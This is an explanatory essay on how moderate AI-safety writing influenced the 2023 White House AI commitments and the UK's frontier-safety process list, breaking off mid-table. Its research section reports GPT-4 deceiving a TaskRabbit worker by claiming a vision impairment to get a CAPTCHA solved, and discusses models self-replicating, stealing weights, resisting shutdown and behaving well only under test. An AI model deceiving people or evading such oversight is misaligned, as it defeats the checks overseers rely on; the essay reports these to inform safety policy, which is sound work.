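# How moderate AI safety writing shaped the 2023 White House commitments and the Bletchley safety processes

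## The two documents and how influence on them can be judged

In July 2023 the United States government published a set of promises by leading artificial intelligence companies to make their systems safer. In October the United Kingdom government published a catalogue of safety practices that such companies might adopt. Many of the ideas in both documents had already circulated among researchers and grant-makers who thought that AI might cause a catastrophe and who wanted testing, with limits that would depend on the results. The influence of their writing on the two documents is hard to establish because other people had proposed some of the same ideas.

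### The July commitments and the British list

On 21 July 2023 the Biden White House announced that seven companies had made eight voluntary commitments, which range from testing models before release to research on bias and privacy. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a database copy of the announcement, lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text of the commitments is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful overall than any released at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The law firm Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) describes the commitments as non-binding, and the administration presented them as a stopgap until there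 was regulation. Eight more companies signed up on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, five days before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Ministers had asked the leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, and the document was a companion to those policies, listing nine processes against which readers could compare them. Officials wrote it for a very small number of companies and called it a "potential menu". The processes were voluntary, and officials warned that some of the practices might prove infeasible or undesirable.

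### The moderate premise

Moderate safety writing here means work by people who think the danger of an AI catastrophe is real, are unsure how large it is or how hard to prevent, and believe that tests can show when developers ought to slow down. Luke Muehlhauser (2023), an employee of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, stated the premise clearly in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*. He called existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) "a plausible and urgent concern", though he was "more agnostic about this risk's likelihood, shape, and tractability" than a recent op-ed in TIME. He thought that the United States generally over-regulates and that most people underrate the benefits of fast innovation, but he made an exception for AI because half of the experts who had answered a survey saw a reasonable chance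 of an extremely bad outcome.

The op-ed was almost certainly Eliezer Yudkowsky's, published in TIME on 29 March 2023. Yudkowsky expected that a superhuman AI built under anything like current conditions would kill everyone, and he wanted a moratorium on large training runs that was "indefinite and worldwide". He disagreed with the moderates partly about tests. He thought a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing, and a plan to stop at that threshold would then be of little use.

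A different group of critics put present harms first. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harm to what people and corporations already do with automated systems, and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices. It comes from four researchers known for a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

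"Moderate" describes a position rather than membership of a group, and some people fit the description only in part. Holden Karnofsky, a colleague of Muehlhauser's at Open Philanthropy, is hard to classify. In *We're Not Ready*, published the day the British list came out, Karnofsky (2023) put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI (AI that pursues something other than what its developers and users intend) at between 10 and 90 per cent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI relatively soon on the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation and covering hardware as well as models. This position is much closer to Yudkowsky's than to anything either government published.

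He is a moderate because he backed promises to pause under stated conditions instead of campaigning for a pause. He feared that such a campaign would produce a pause that left out some countries, and that research would move to wherever the rules were weakest. People who thought the danger remote could also accept the conditional promises, because they expected the conditions never to arise.

Moderates could also want more than voluntary promises. The essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* strongly supports company policies of this kind but flatly denies that they can replace regulation. The line between moderates and those worried about present harms was also blurry. In VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Alondra Nelson, who had left the Biden administration that February, cited a working group's view that present-day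 harms and uncertain future hazards both needed urgent attention.

### What the terms mean

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The boundary moves with the technology, and people drew it in different places. The White House counted only models stronger than any yet released, while the British government also included models that matched the best. Muehlhauser suggested drawing the line by compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, which engineers often count in arithmetic operations. His example was a model trained with as much compute as a billion dollars could then buy. Compute has the advantage that people can measure it before the model exists, without waiting for tests of its capability.

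Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, which is why the safety literature devotes so much space to security. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief with the weights can train the model to stop refusing, as Karnofsky explained in a later primer, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Even perfect safeguards on the company's own service would not prevent misuse of a stolen copy.

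An example from the same primer shows how the remaining terms fit together. Suppose the worry is that a model could guide an amateur through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer chooses a risk threshold in advance, meaning a test result or level of risk that triggers a set response. Karnofsky imagined a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 per cent. From then on, the developer may offer the model to the public only if determined users cannot extract such advice from it, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even keep the model.

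To check whether a model is near the threshold, the developer runs a dangerous capability evaluation, a test of whether the model can do something that could cause severe harm. The ideal experiment would give amateurs a laboratory and the model, give a control group only the laboratory, and see who produced a weapon, but nobody can run it. Researchers can have volunteers attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive, so most tests are much simpler, often just questions about biology or chemistry. If a model fails at something strictly easier than coaching a weapon-maker, it probably cannot coach one. Passing is weaker evidence, since the model may have memorised the answers. Failure can also be misleading, if a different prompt or further training would have brought out the ability, so developers can set the trigger somewhat below the level that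 worries them.

Red-teaming tests whether the protections hold. Testers attack or misuse the system as an adversary would, and in the strict form that Karnofsky described, they approve the safeguards only if their own attacks fail. Under a responsible scaling policy, a company promises to build or release more capable models only if the protections it set for each threshold are in place. The British government called this "responsible capability scaling".

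### Five kinds of evidence

Moderate writing influenced a document if the document would have been different without it. Nobody can test this directly, so any judgment has to rely on indirect evidence, which varies a good deal in strength.

The easiest evidence of influence to find is earlier publication. Muehlhauser posted his list on 17 April 2023, three months before the White House announcement. Among other things, he wanted the government to require strict information security for frontier models, with protection against insiders as well as hackers, and safety testing that included an independent auditor. The July commitments include similar but voluntary measures. He therefore can't have taken the ideas from the commitments, but the dates show only that officials could have read him. Muehlhauser wrote that none of the ideas were original to him, and his example of such testing was a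 report that OpenAI had published about GPT-4. OpenAI then became one of the seven signatories, so this practice, at least, may have reached the White House directly from a company.

Shared wording is better evidence of influence when the words are unusual. Almost any two documents about safety will contain "risk assessment", but the White House also asked companies to test whether models can copy themselves, or "self-replicate", and the UK government wanted tests for "autonomous replication and adaptation". This is a specialist's worry that an official starting from consumer protection or ordinary computer security would probably not have thought of. Another example is "responsible capability scaling", which adds one word to the "Responsible Scaling" in the title of the policy Anthropic had announced the month before. Even unusual wording can come second-hand, since a researcher's phrase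 may enter a company's policy and reach a ministry from there.

Acknowledgements are another source of evidence about influence. The British list ends with thanks to nine organisations and four Oxford academics. Two of the organisations, the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI, belong to the part of the field that worries about catastrophe. Others, such as the British Computer Society and the Ada Lovelace Institute, do not. Officials thanked them all together for commenting on drafts, discussing research questions and suggesting practices, without recording who did what. They also showed the document to the companies before publication. The thanks therefore prove contact, but not whether a given institute supplied a central idea or corrected a paragraph. The American commitments have no acknowledgements. The fact sheet in AGORA names 20 governments the administration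 had consulted and mentions a June meeting between Biden and AI experts in San Francisco, but does not name the experts.

A fourth kind of evidence is personal connections, such as researchers who take government jobs, advisers to officials, and board members who also work for another organization. Muehlhauser disclosed that he sat on Anthropic's board, and Karnofsky that he was married to Anthropic's president. In May 2023, the President and Vice President met four chief executives, including Anthropic's. These connections form a short possible route of influence from Open Philanthropy to the White House, but the disclosures don't show what Anthropic's chief executive proposed in the meeting, and Muehlhauser stressed that his opinions were not the company's.

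Enough testimony about the drafting would settle most questions, ideally from someone who was in the room and remembers which text the drafters had in front of them. Karnofsky's testimony comes close for one idea, responsible scaling policies. In the Carnegie Endowment primer he stated that he had worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to define these policies and argue for them in public. In *We're Not Ready* he added that he had spent much of the preceding months trying to get them adopted. This is good evidence of where the idea came from, but weaker evidence of how it entered the British list, because he pointed only to a minister's speech and the summit programme, where the phrase appears. Witnesses also have interests, since an advocate may be tempted to exaggerate his part and an official has some reason to play down outside influence.

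### Why resemblance proves little

Similarity without any of these traces is weak evidence of influence, because the same proposals could have come from several sources. For example, moderates wanted model weights protected so that dangerous models would not spread, but companies also had a commercial reason to protect them. The July commitments describe unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", and after the May meeting the companies asked the White House for a further session on cybersecurity. The Associated Press, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), described the administration as having brokered the safeguards, which suggests that the text reflects the wishes of more than one party.

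Labels on AI-generated content are a similar case. Both governments included them, and so did the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. But while attacking the letter, the Stochastic Parrots authors pointed out that they had proposed some of its recommendations in 2021, including "provenance and watermarking systems" (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

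The two documents are not independent. British officials wrote that six of their nine processes matched promises leading companies had already made in July. If one of those six resembles a research paper, the officials may have taken it from the White House commitments rather than from the paper.

Bug bounties, which are rewards that companies pay to outsiders who find and report flaws in their software, could easily be mistaken for evidence of Muehlhauser's influence. His April list has an item on incident reporting, which he compared to schemes for disclosing vulnerabilities, and the July commitments have a clause on rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses in AI systems. But companies can satisfy the clause by adding AI to their "existing bug bounty programs", so the signatories were plainly familiar with the practice, which came from software security. The British government also made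 the comparison with software security, but noted that engineers can usually patch a software bug, while it may be unclear how to repair a fault in a model, or even what should count as one.

That difference is a better place to look for the influence of safety researchers, because someone had to extend an old practice to cover more than security holes. The July clause also covers "unsafe behaviors", and the British list of reportable faults includes misalignment, along with biased output and ways to get past a model's refusals.

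## What funders and their advisers proposed, 2022 to April 2023

Holden Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy published advice on AI policy before the US or UK government acted. Karnofsky, then the organisation's co-chief executive, wrote a series of posts in 2022 and early 2023, many of them on his blog, Cold Takes. He hoped that AI companies would adopt voluntary standards, and he advised governments to do rather little for the time being. Muehlhauser published a list of proposals in April 2023, all of them for laws or government programmes.

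Muehlhauser saw the danger much as Karnofsky did. He wrote that his opinions assumed a similar strategic picture, and he had given Karnofsky detailed comments on a draft of one of the 2022 posts. They differed mainly about how much a government could usefully do at once.

### From an uncertain danger to standards

Karnofsky was worried about "transformative AI", meaning systems able to do everything people do to advance science and technology. Nobody at Open Philanthropy could say with confidence how dangerous such systems would be. When Open Philanthropy announced an essay contest on the subject in March 2023, it gave the judges' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe if someone built artificial general intelligence by 2070. The estimates ranged from about 5 to about 50 per cent.

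In *Racing through a minefield* (2022), Karnofsky asked what a company should do if it was about to build a very powerful system and could not tell whether the system was safe. He compared AI developers to people racing across a minefield where a single mine can kill them all. A company that hurries may cause a catastrophe, but if it waits, a less careful rival may get there first. Karnofsky did not expect commercial motives to solve this. Even if building a safe system took only 10 per cent more work, there might be many developers, and some might skip the extra work.

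Karnofsky wanted research on how dangerous AI might become, separate from the work of making products behave well. Ordinary testing would not settle this, because when a company trains a model out of the bad behaviour it notices, the model may instead learn to behave badly only when nobody can stop it. Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century* suggests that researchers could deliberately, and carefully, train a model to deceive people, much as medical researchers give mice cancer, to see how the deception arises and whether existing safety methods remove it. A clear demonstration of the danger might persuade more people to be cautious. Evidence that the danger was low would also help, because careful developers could then move faster.

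Karnofsky hoped that this research would lead to standards. Once there were reasonable tests for danger, the leading companies would promise not to build or deploy a system that the tests showed to be dangerous. His precedent was Google's 2018 statement that it would not design AI for weapons. Newer companies would feel some pressure to make the same promise, since refusing would put off potential employees and investors. Governments would eventually write similar principles into regulations and treaties and look for projects that broke them. Karnofsky compared this monitoring to the way the United States watches for secret nuclear weapons programmes, and he accepted that enforcement might go as far as cyberattacks or military force.

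Karnofsky knew that a company would have plenty of room to decide what counted as showing that a system was safe. He still thought it would help a good deal if companies agreed in advance that certain evidence was not good enough. He also thought that a company's promise not to deploy unsafe systems would make it harder for people inside the company to deploy one. He saw standards as a way to buy time, but also as a commercial reason for companies to get better at safety and security, since they would have to demonstrate safety and strong security before they could sell a product.

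The scheme depended on security, because one company's caution achieves little if a careless group can steal its model. Karnofsky thought protecting model weights could become unusually hard, because they might become valuable enough for a state to go to great lengths to steal them. He doubted that companies could solve the problem just by hiring from the existing security industry, and found it plausible that one more good person working on security would help as much as one more working on alignment.

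Karnofsky based *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) heavily on conversations with his colleague Ajeya Cotra, the researcher Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. The post is about technical methods rather than policy, but the Alignment Research Center was also working on safety standards by early 2023.

### What Karnofsky asked of companies

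Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help*, from 20 February 2023, contains a template for a safety standard. A company would state that a system is dangerous if "we observe that it's able to ___", and name the safety and security measures it would then take. Seven months later, Anthropic announced a responsible scaling policy, which has the same basic structure.

In his post on jobs, Karnofsky suggested how someone might work out the missing details, though he did not supply them himself. People believed that the AI systems of early 2023 were not dangerous to humanity, so a researcher could ask exactly what those systems could not do and how anyone would notice when that changed. He also imagined outside auditors checking whether systems met the standards, to reduce conflicts of interest. He wrote that companies and non-profits had already begun some work of this kind.

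Much of the rest of his advice was about helping a company keep such a promise when it became expensive. Shareholders might sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable but dangerous system, so Karnofsky liked the idea of AI companies becoming public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit, or putting themselves under the control of a non-profit. He wanted companies to choose employees and investors who would accept losses for the sake of safety. He also wanted companies to decide in advance when they would stop training more powerful models, and whom they would tell if they thought they were building something dangerous. He thought commitments about such decisions should generally be non-binding, because nobody could predict the future in enough detail to write binding ones.

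He also asked companies to avoid hype, and thought they should generally put out fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers. Publicity could attract money and careless competitors while safety research was still at an early stage. He thought it at least 10 per cent likely that someone would develop transformative AI within ten years, which left little time to waste.

Karnofsky wrote that, for each of his suggestions, he could name more than one company that had already made a serious effort at it, beyond what profit alone would require.

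He was less interested in some measures that companies advertised as good for society. He supported some efforts to stop people from making pornography or misleading images with AI, but did not think they were a key way to reduce the risks he cared about. He is therefore an unlikely source for the labels on AI-generated content that both governments asked for later that year. He also thought companies generally should not try to get governments to pay more attention to AI, though he saw some value in getting to know policymakers.

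### Why Karnofsky was wary of government action

Four days later, Karnofsky wrote in *How major governments can help with the most important century*, on Cold Takes, that he was "honestly nervous about most possible ways that governments could get involved". He thought people knew very little about what the important situations would look like, and that governments find it much harder than companies to drop rules that no longer make sense. He also worried that governments were too keen to build powerful AI before other countries did, and that they didn't see quickly enough that it might endanger everyone at once.

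His first suggestion was therefore to avoid acting too early, for example by increasing research on making AI more capable. He thought governments should hire and educate people who could think carefully about the worst risks, and get to know leading researchers and companies so that they could handle a crisis more smoothly. He wanted good intelligence on AI in other countries, partly so that a government would not start racing against a rival that was not close to deploying dangerous systems. He also favoured public money for alignment research. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency, together spent more than $10 billion a year and could shape what researchers worked on.

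Karnofsky mentioned enforcement only when discussing information security. He thought governments could help the key AI companies with security, and perhaps even compel them to improve it, because governments were often better than companies at stopping determined and well-funded thieves.

He wanted governments to keep their options open on regulation, and pointed to an example in Slow Boring, the newsletter of the journalist Matthew Yglesias. He probably meant *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea* (2022), which described how the most advanced chip factories all depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Yglesias thought this might give governments a way to regulate AI, since AI laboratories need very large numbers of chips.

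Karnofsky then went to work on standards himself. On 23 February, in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023), he announced a leave of around three months or more, starting on 8 March. He wanted to see whether he could help the Alignment Research Center and others write standards that would offer real protection and that major companies would likely accept. The companies would enforce the standards themselves at first, and governments might do so later. He reported "significant interest from some AI labs". If he was right, some companies were considering promises of this kind more than two months before their chief executives met the President in May. Karnofsky was not a neutral witness, but he had little reason to invent the interest, since his new project depended on it.

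### Muehlhauser's twelve ideas

Muehlhauser published his list on 17 April 2023, less than two months after Karnofsky had advised governments to wait. He explained that recent advances in AI had led many people to ask him for policy ideas. He said that the opinions were his own rather than Open Philanthropy's, that none of the ideas was original to him, and that closer study might show that any of them would do more harm than good. To his knowledge, none was ready to implement immediately, though experts had begun to draft the details of most. He was looking for measures that would reduce the risk on average across a range of scenarios.

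Muehlhauser wanted the law to require safety testing, partly by an independent auditor, but he did not say what the tests should measure or what should happen to a model that did badly. Karnofsky's template does link a test result to a response, but it leaves enforcement to the company.

**Security.** Muehlhauser's security rules would cover buildings, computers and staff, both during and after training. He also proposed controls on the export of frontier models to anyone. Read literally, this would presumably stop a company from publishing its model weights. He would also have restricted some access through APIs, which let a customer's software use a model while the weights stay with the developer. The customer can collect the model's answers and use them to train a smaller model that performs about as well, so a model's abilities can spread even if its weights are secure.

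Muehlhauser wanted the government to fund research on defensive information security, alignment, model testing and interpretability, which is the study of how a model works internally. He thought even very broad funding for security would help, but he was more careful about the other subjects because funding that officials defined too loosely could advance AI's capabilities faster than its safety. He also proposed a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that companies could work together on safety and security. Karnofsky had seen the same difficulty in *Racing through a minefield*, where he hoped that rival companies might agree not to race.

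Developers would have to report certain incidents, including close calls, to a regulator, as airlines do. The regulator could keep many of the reports confidential. It would learn from them where the dangers were and could quickly change its rules.

Muehlhauser wanted clearer rules on when developers are liable for harm, especially definite physical or financial harm, including harm caused by careless security. He was particularly concerned about models that carry out actions. A company that expected to pay for accidents would have a reason to spend more on preventing them.

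**Licensing.** A licence is government permission that a developer needs before training or releasing certain models. Muehlhauser proposed one licence for developing a frontier model and another for assembling the large number of chips needed to train one. The government would also track advanced chips, perhaps using the threshold in the October 2022 US export controls. He thought the rest of the system depended on these measures. Officials cannot easily enforce security rules on a model they do not know about, and a developer with undeclared chips could escape most other rules.

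Muehlhauser suggested that the law require security features on advanced chips. These could show whether the owner was complying with export controls, monitor the chip's activity without revealing trade secrets, limit how it connects to other chips, or let someone turn it off remotely in an emergency. Manufacturers could add some of these features to existing chips by updating their built-in software, but features in the silicon would be harder to tamper with. Because a cyberattack could interfere with remote shutdown, he also suggested giving large computing clusters a power switch with no network connection. As far as he knew, most data centres did not have one, and he mentioned a fire in Strasbourg that was worse because the data centre lacked a power cut-off.

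The economist Tyler Cowen responded in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety*. He could accept some of the ideas if officials applied them liberally, and pointed out that requiring regulatory consent for new iPhones has not done much harm to progress. But he could not tell how strict the testing, security and licensing rules would be, or who would decide. He strongly opposed the chip features, which sounded to him like "a complete surveillance society, at least as far as computers are concerned", and predicted that they would drive a lot of activity underground. He also opposed making developers liable for harm from a general-purpose technology.

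Cowen's question about strictness was fair, since the list does not specify how strict a licence would be. Muehlhauser's description fits both a form that every applicant fills in and a ban on nearly all new frontier models.

### Slowing AI later

Muehlhauser left out rules whose only benefit would be to slow AI down, such as a law to stop developers from relying on "fair use" when they train language models. Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. He granted that such a law might buy useful time, but his priority was to create the ability to slow AI during the most dangerous period, which he expected to come later. Most of his twelve ideas would help with that. A licensing office that began by approving almost everything could become stricter once models were more dangerous, whereas a copyright rule might slow developers in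 2023 but have little effect later.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people in the field had already thought seriously about slowing AI at some point in the future but had neglected slowing it now.

The disagreement is about whether governments would create the necessary powers in time and then recognise when to use them. If officials missed the critical moment, as Yudkowsky feared developers would, the powers would be worthless. Muehlhauser admitted that some of his ideas were less politically realistic than others, but added that politics could shift quickly. Someone more pessimistic about Congress would have had good reason to take whatever delay was available in 2023.

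Cowen also accused Muehlhauser of inconsistency, asking why he would regulate AI so heavily while leaving alone the government spending that speeds it up, and wondering whether he was "a closet accelerationist". But Muehlhauser had discussed this spending in a footnote. He wrote that a year earlier he had weakly favoured subsidies for American chip factories and AI research, but now thought, also weakly, that they probably did more harm than good because they were likely to bring powerful AI sooner.

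Muehlhauser explained in the same footnote why the list included no treaty or international agency. He thought the world needed global regulation but had not seen a proposal he expected to be both feasible and effective. He wanted the United States to act first and then persuade other influential countries to follow, as it had done with its chip controls.

### What companies could promise without a law

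A company could adopt several of Muehlhauser's ideas voluntarily. It could test its models, allow outside audits, secure its model weights, fund safety research, report accidents and install a shutdown switch in its data centre. It could also choose not to publish its weights, which would achieve part of what he wanted from export controls.

But such a promise does not bind the company's competitors. Yglesias wrote in 2022 that the leaders of some AI laboratories said their work might cause human extinction, yet the laboratories did not physically disconnect their computers from the internet, which the law requires for computers that deal with nuclear weapons. He blamed competition, since a laboratory that took burdensome precautions would be more likely to lose the race to a less responsible one. Companies acting alone would therefore tend to promise things that were easy or that they wanted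 to do anyway. The problem is smaller if all the leading companies make the same promise, although the promise still does not bind companies that have not signed it.

Other items needed government action. A company cannot license its rivals, exempt itself from antitrust law or decide how courts will assign blame for an accident. Nor can it set up a regulator to collect failure reports from every company, though it can share its own. Manufacturers could add the chip features voluntarily, but AI laboratories mostly use chips that Nvidia and AMD design, so a promise from the laboratories would not have been enough.

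Some people accepted the voluntary measures as a start. For Our Posterity's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* rejects both shutting AI down and simply going ahead. It recommends a crash programme of alignment research, with companies regulating themselves and independent organisations such as the Alignment Research Center monitoring them. In Cold Takes' *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century*, from January 2024, Karnofsky wrote that company self-enforcement was not good enough in the long run but was a good way to try out and improve policies.

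This limits what anyone can conclude from the ideas missing from the two government documents. The July commitments were voluntary promises by companies, so they could not have included a licence or a liability rule, even if White House officials had agreed with Muehlhauser. The ideas on his list that could have entered the commitments were mostly about testing, security and research.

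## How research papers turned the proposals into specific practices, March to July 2023

Between March and July 2023, researchers worked out much of what the tests should measure, which neither Karnofsky's template for a safety standard nor Muehlhauser's list had specified. The researchers worked for AI companies, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford, and several contributed to more than one of the main papers. Companies could adopt most of their suggestions without waiting for a law.

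### What to test for

OpenAI published an early example of outside testing when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It had recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry to disinformation, to probe the model. It acknowledged that its choice of experts probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. One of the testers, ARC, checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

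OpenAI called this a form of power-seeking. Money and computers make most goals easier to reach, and a system cannot pursue its goal once someone switches it off. A capable enough system might therefore gather resources and avoid shutdown even if nobody told it to.

A language model on its own only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run the code it wrote, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this system could earn money, set up more copies and make itself more robust if it started with a cloud server, a small amount of money and an account with a language model service.

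ARC also tested the model on smaller tasks, including phishing a particular person (tricking them with a fake message), installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces on the current one, and making sensible plans that took its own vulnerabilities into account. Another task was to get people to do simple jobs through TaskRabbit, a website for hiring casual workers. The model asked one worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs, and the worker asked whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

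ARC nevertheless found the model ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. This finding was preliminary because ARC had tested several early versions of GPT-4 but not the one OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and sometimes solved problems better. Weakness in those areas had limited the earlier versions. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). OpenAI accepted that a reliable judgment would require ARC to test the released version with fine-tuning. In describing the test, OpenAI did not say what it would have done if GPT-4 had succeeded.

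ARC's testing team later became METR and published a fuller study of the same ability. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Koba Sato and colleagues (2023) called the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation", where adaptation means coping with new obstacles. Their agents could complete only the easiest tasks.

A different GPT-4 tester showed how much a model's abilities depend on the tools connected to it. The tester gave GPT-4 tools for searching the chemical literature, checking suppliers' catalogues and planning how to make a compound, then asked for an alternative to a leukaemia drug. The system found some for sale, and the tester had one delivered home, although the supplier had insisted on a university or laboratory address. The drug was a harmless choice, but OpenAI noted that someone could use the same method to find alternatives to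 dangerous compounds.

In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out a much broader programme of tests. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Paul Christiano of ARC. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society and politics.

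They listed nine dangerous capabilities. Four would be useful to almost anyone who wanted to attack or control other people: breaking into computer systems, persuading and manipulating people, planning political strategy, and acquiring weapons. The others include deception, long-term planning, building new AI systems, and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being trained, tested or put to real use. The last, "self-proliferation", is close to what ARC had tested, but it also covers a model breaking out of the computer system it runs on and stealing its own weights.

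Shevlane and colleagues separated what a model can do from what it tends to do. Dangerous capability evaluations measure what it can do. To measure what it tends to do, they proposed "alignment evaluations", which would check, for example, whether a model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it or resists being shut down. The TaskRabbit episode illustrates the difference, because it shows that GPT-4 could deceive a person to finish a task but gives little evidence of how often the model would do so in ordinary use.

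The researchers expected alignment evaluations to be harder to build. A model may write that it does not object to being shut down, but that is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. A model that can recognise a test might also behave well only during tests. They therefore suggested a cautious rule of thumb: a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment.

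This rule made the proposal much more practical in 2023, because ARC and OpenAI had already tried some tests of capability, while nobody had a convincing test of alignment. The July commitments referred to dangerous capabilities and did not mention alignment.

### Fifty practices and 51 experts

By spring 2023 there were dozens of suggestions for AI companies, and it was unclear which had wide support. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, collected 50 practices and asked experts whether companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should follow them. They took the practices from what companies already did or planned, published proposals and conversations with experts. They hoped that companies would experiment, that the best practices would become formal standards, and that lawmakers would eventually write them into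 law.

The team, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 92 people and received 51 replies between 26 April and 8 May. On average, 85.2 per cent of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6 per cent disagreed. Seven practices had the support of 98 per cent of respondents, including risk assessment before release, dangerous capability evaluations, red-teaming by outsiders and third-party model audits.

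Notifying other laboratories before releasing a powerful model was the only practice without majority support. Disagreement was highest, at 16.2 per cent, over a rule against releasing models much more capable than existing ones. Respondents were also less keen on letting researchers from rival companies examine a model before its release, and on notifying a government or the people the model would harm.

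Company staff were the most favourable group overall, but they were less favourable towards practices that might reduce a company's control over its own decisions. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated notifying a government 0.5 on average, compared with 1.5 among academics and 1.0 among people in civil society. They rated pausing development after finding a sufficiently dangerous capability 1.4, compared with 1.9 among everyone else. With so few respondents, neither difference was statistically significant.

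The headline figures probably overstate how much the respondents agreed. Schuett and colleagues deliberately kept the statements general, and suspected that this made people more likely to agree. They also did not specify when a company should start these practices, so one respondent may have had the following year in mind and another the time when somebody was close to building artificial general intelligence.

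The survey was also not an independent check on what the moderates believed. About half the respondents worked at AI companies, and Schuett and colleagues admitted that they had probably favoured experts they already knew. The 33 respondents who let the Centre publish their names included Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, and 11 of the 33 worked at Google DeepMind. The survey is better evidence about dates, because it shows that people in the companies and people who advised them shared a list of specific practices more than two months before the White House announcement.

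One item on that list helps explain the bug bounties. It covers rewards for reporting "unknown vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities", so safety researchers had widened the practice by May, before the July commitments did the same. But OpenAI had recently announced its own bounty programme, and the White House could have started from that.

The survey left open what a good outside test would look like. In July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) filled in some of the detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wanted outside testers to have experience with the most advanced models, enough time and money, and enough access to test the model under nearly real conditions. Testers should also publish their results or send them to a regulator, taking care with anything private or dangerous. A shallow audit could do harm by giving people false reassurance. ARC's access to GPT-4 fell short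 of this standard because ARC never had the final version.

### What should follow from a bad result

Schuett and colleagues pointed out that it was still unclear what a company should do after finding a dangerous capability. Shevlane and colleagues suggested some answers, starting before training. Researchers could test smaller or earlier models to try to forecast how a larger one would behave, then repeat the tests at intervals during training. If the results were worrying enough, the company should delay or pause the training run. It could then study the cause and change its methods, or train a weaker model instead.

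They also considered how to make a pause easier for a company. It could keep other work ready for the idle computers and avoid promising customers or investors a release date for a particular model. These measures serve the same purpose as Karnofsky's advice about employees and investors, but are more specific.

After training, the company would release the model gradually, giving more people access and loosening restrictions as evidence of its safety grew. The company would continue testing after release, because users might discover abilities it had missed, and it should be ready to withdraw the model. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that the company might also need to test a model before its own programmers used it, in case the model inserted subtle flaws into their code.

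The same test results would determine how much security a model needed. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to consider the model itself as a possible source of harm, along with thieves and disloyal employees. They suggested isolating risky models from other systems, controlling their internet access, and requiring two people to approve any change to the computers that run them.

All of this depends on tests that Shevlane and colleagues warned against trusting too much. A test can cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. A developer might also train a model on the test questions, by accident or to pass an audit. The researchers compared doing so deliberately to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Even without such training, a developer that kept rejecting models that failed might gradually select for models that hide their faults. The researchers suggested keeping some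 tests secret and called evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

Anderljung and colleagues went further in linking results to decisions about release. They described four levels of risk and gave an example of each from biology:

| Result of the risk assessment | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions and some from high school | No extra restrictions |
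| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Careful monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and limits on who can have the weights |
| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps to design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release with strong safeguards, such as checks on who the users are |
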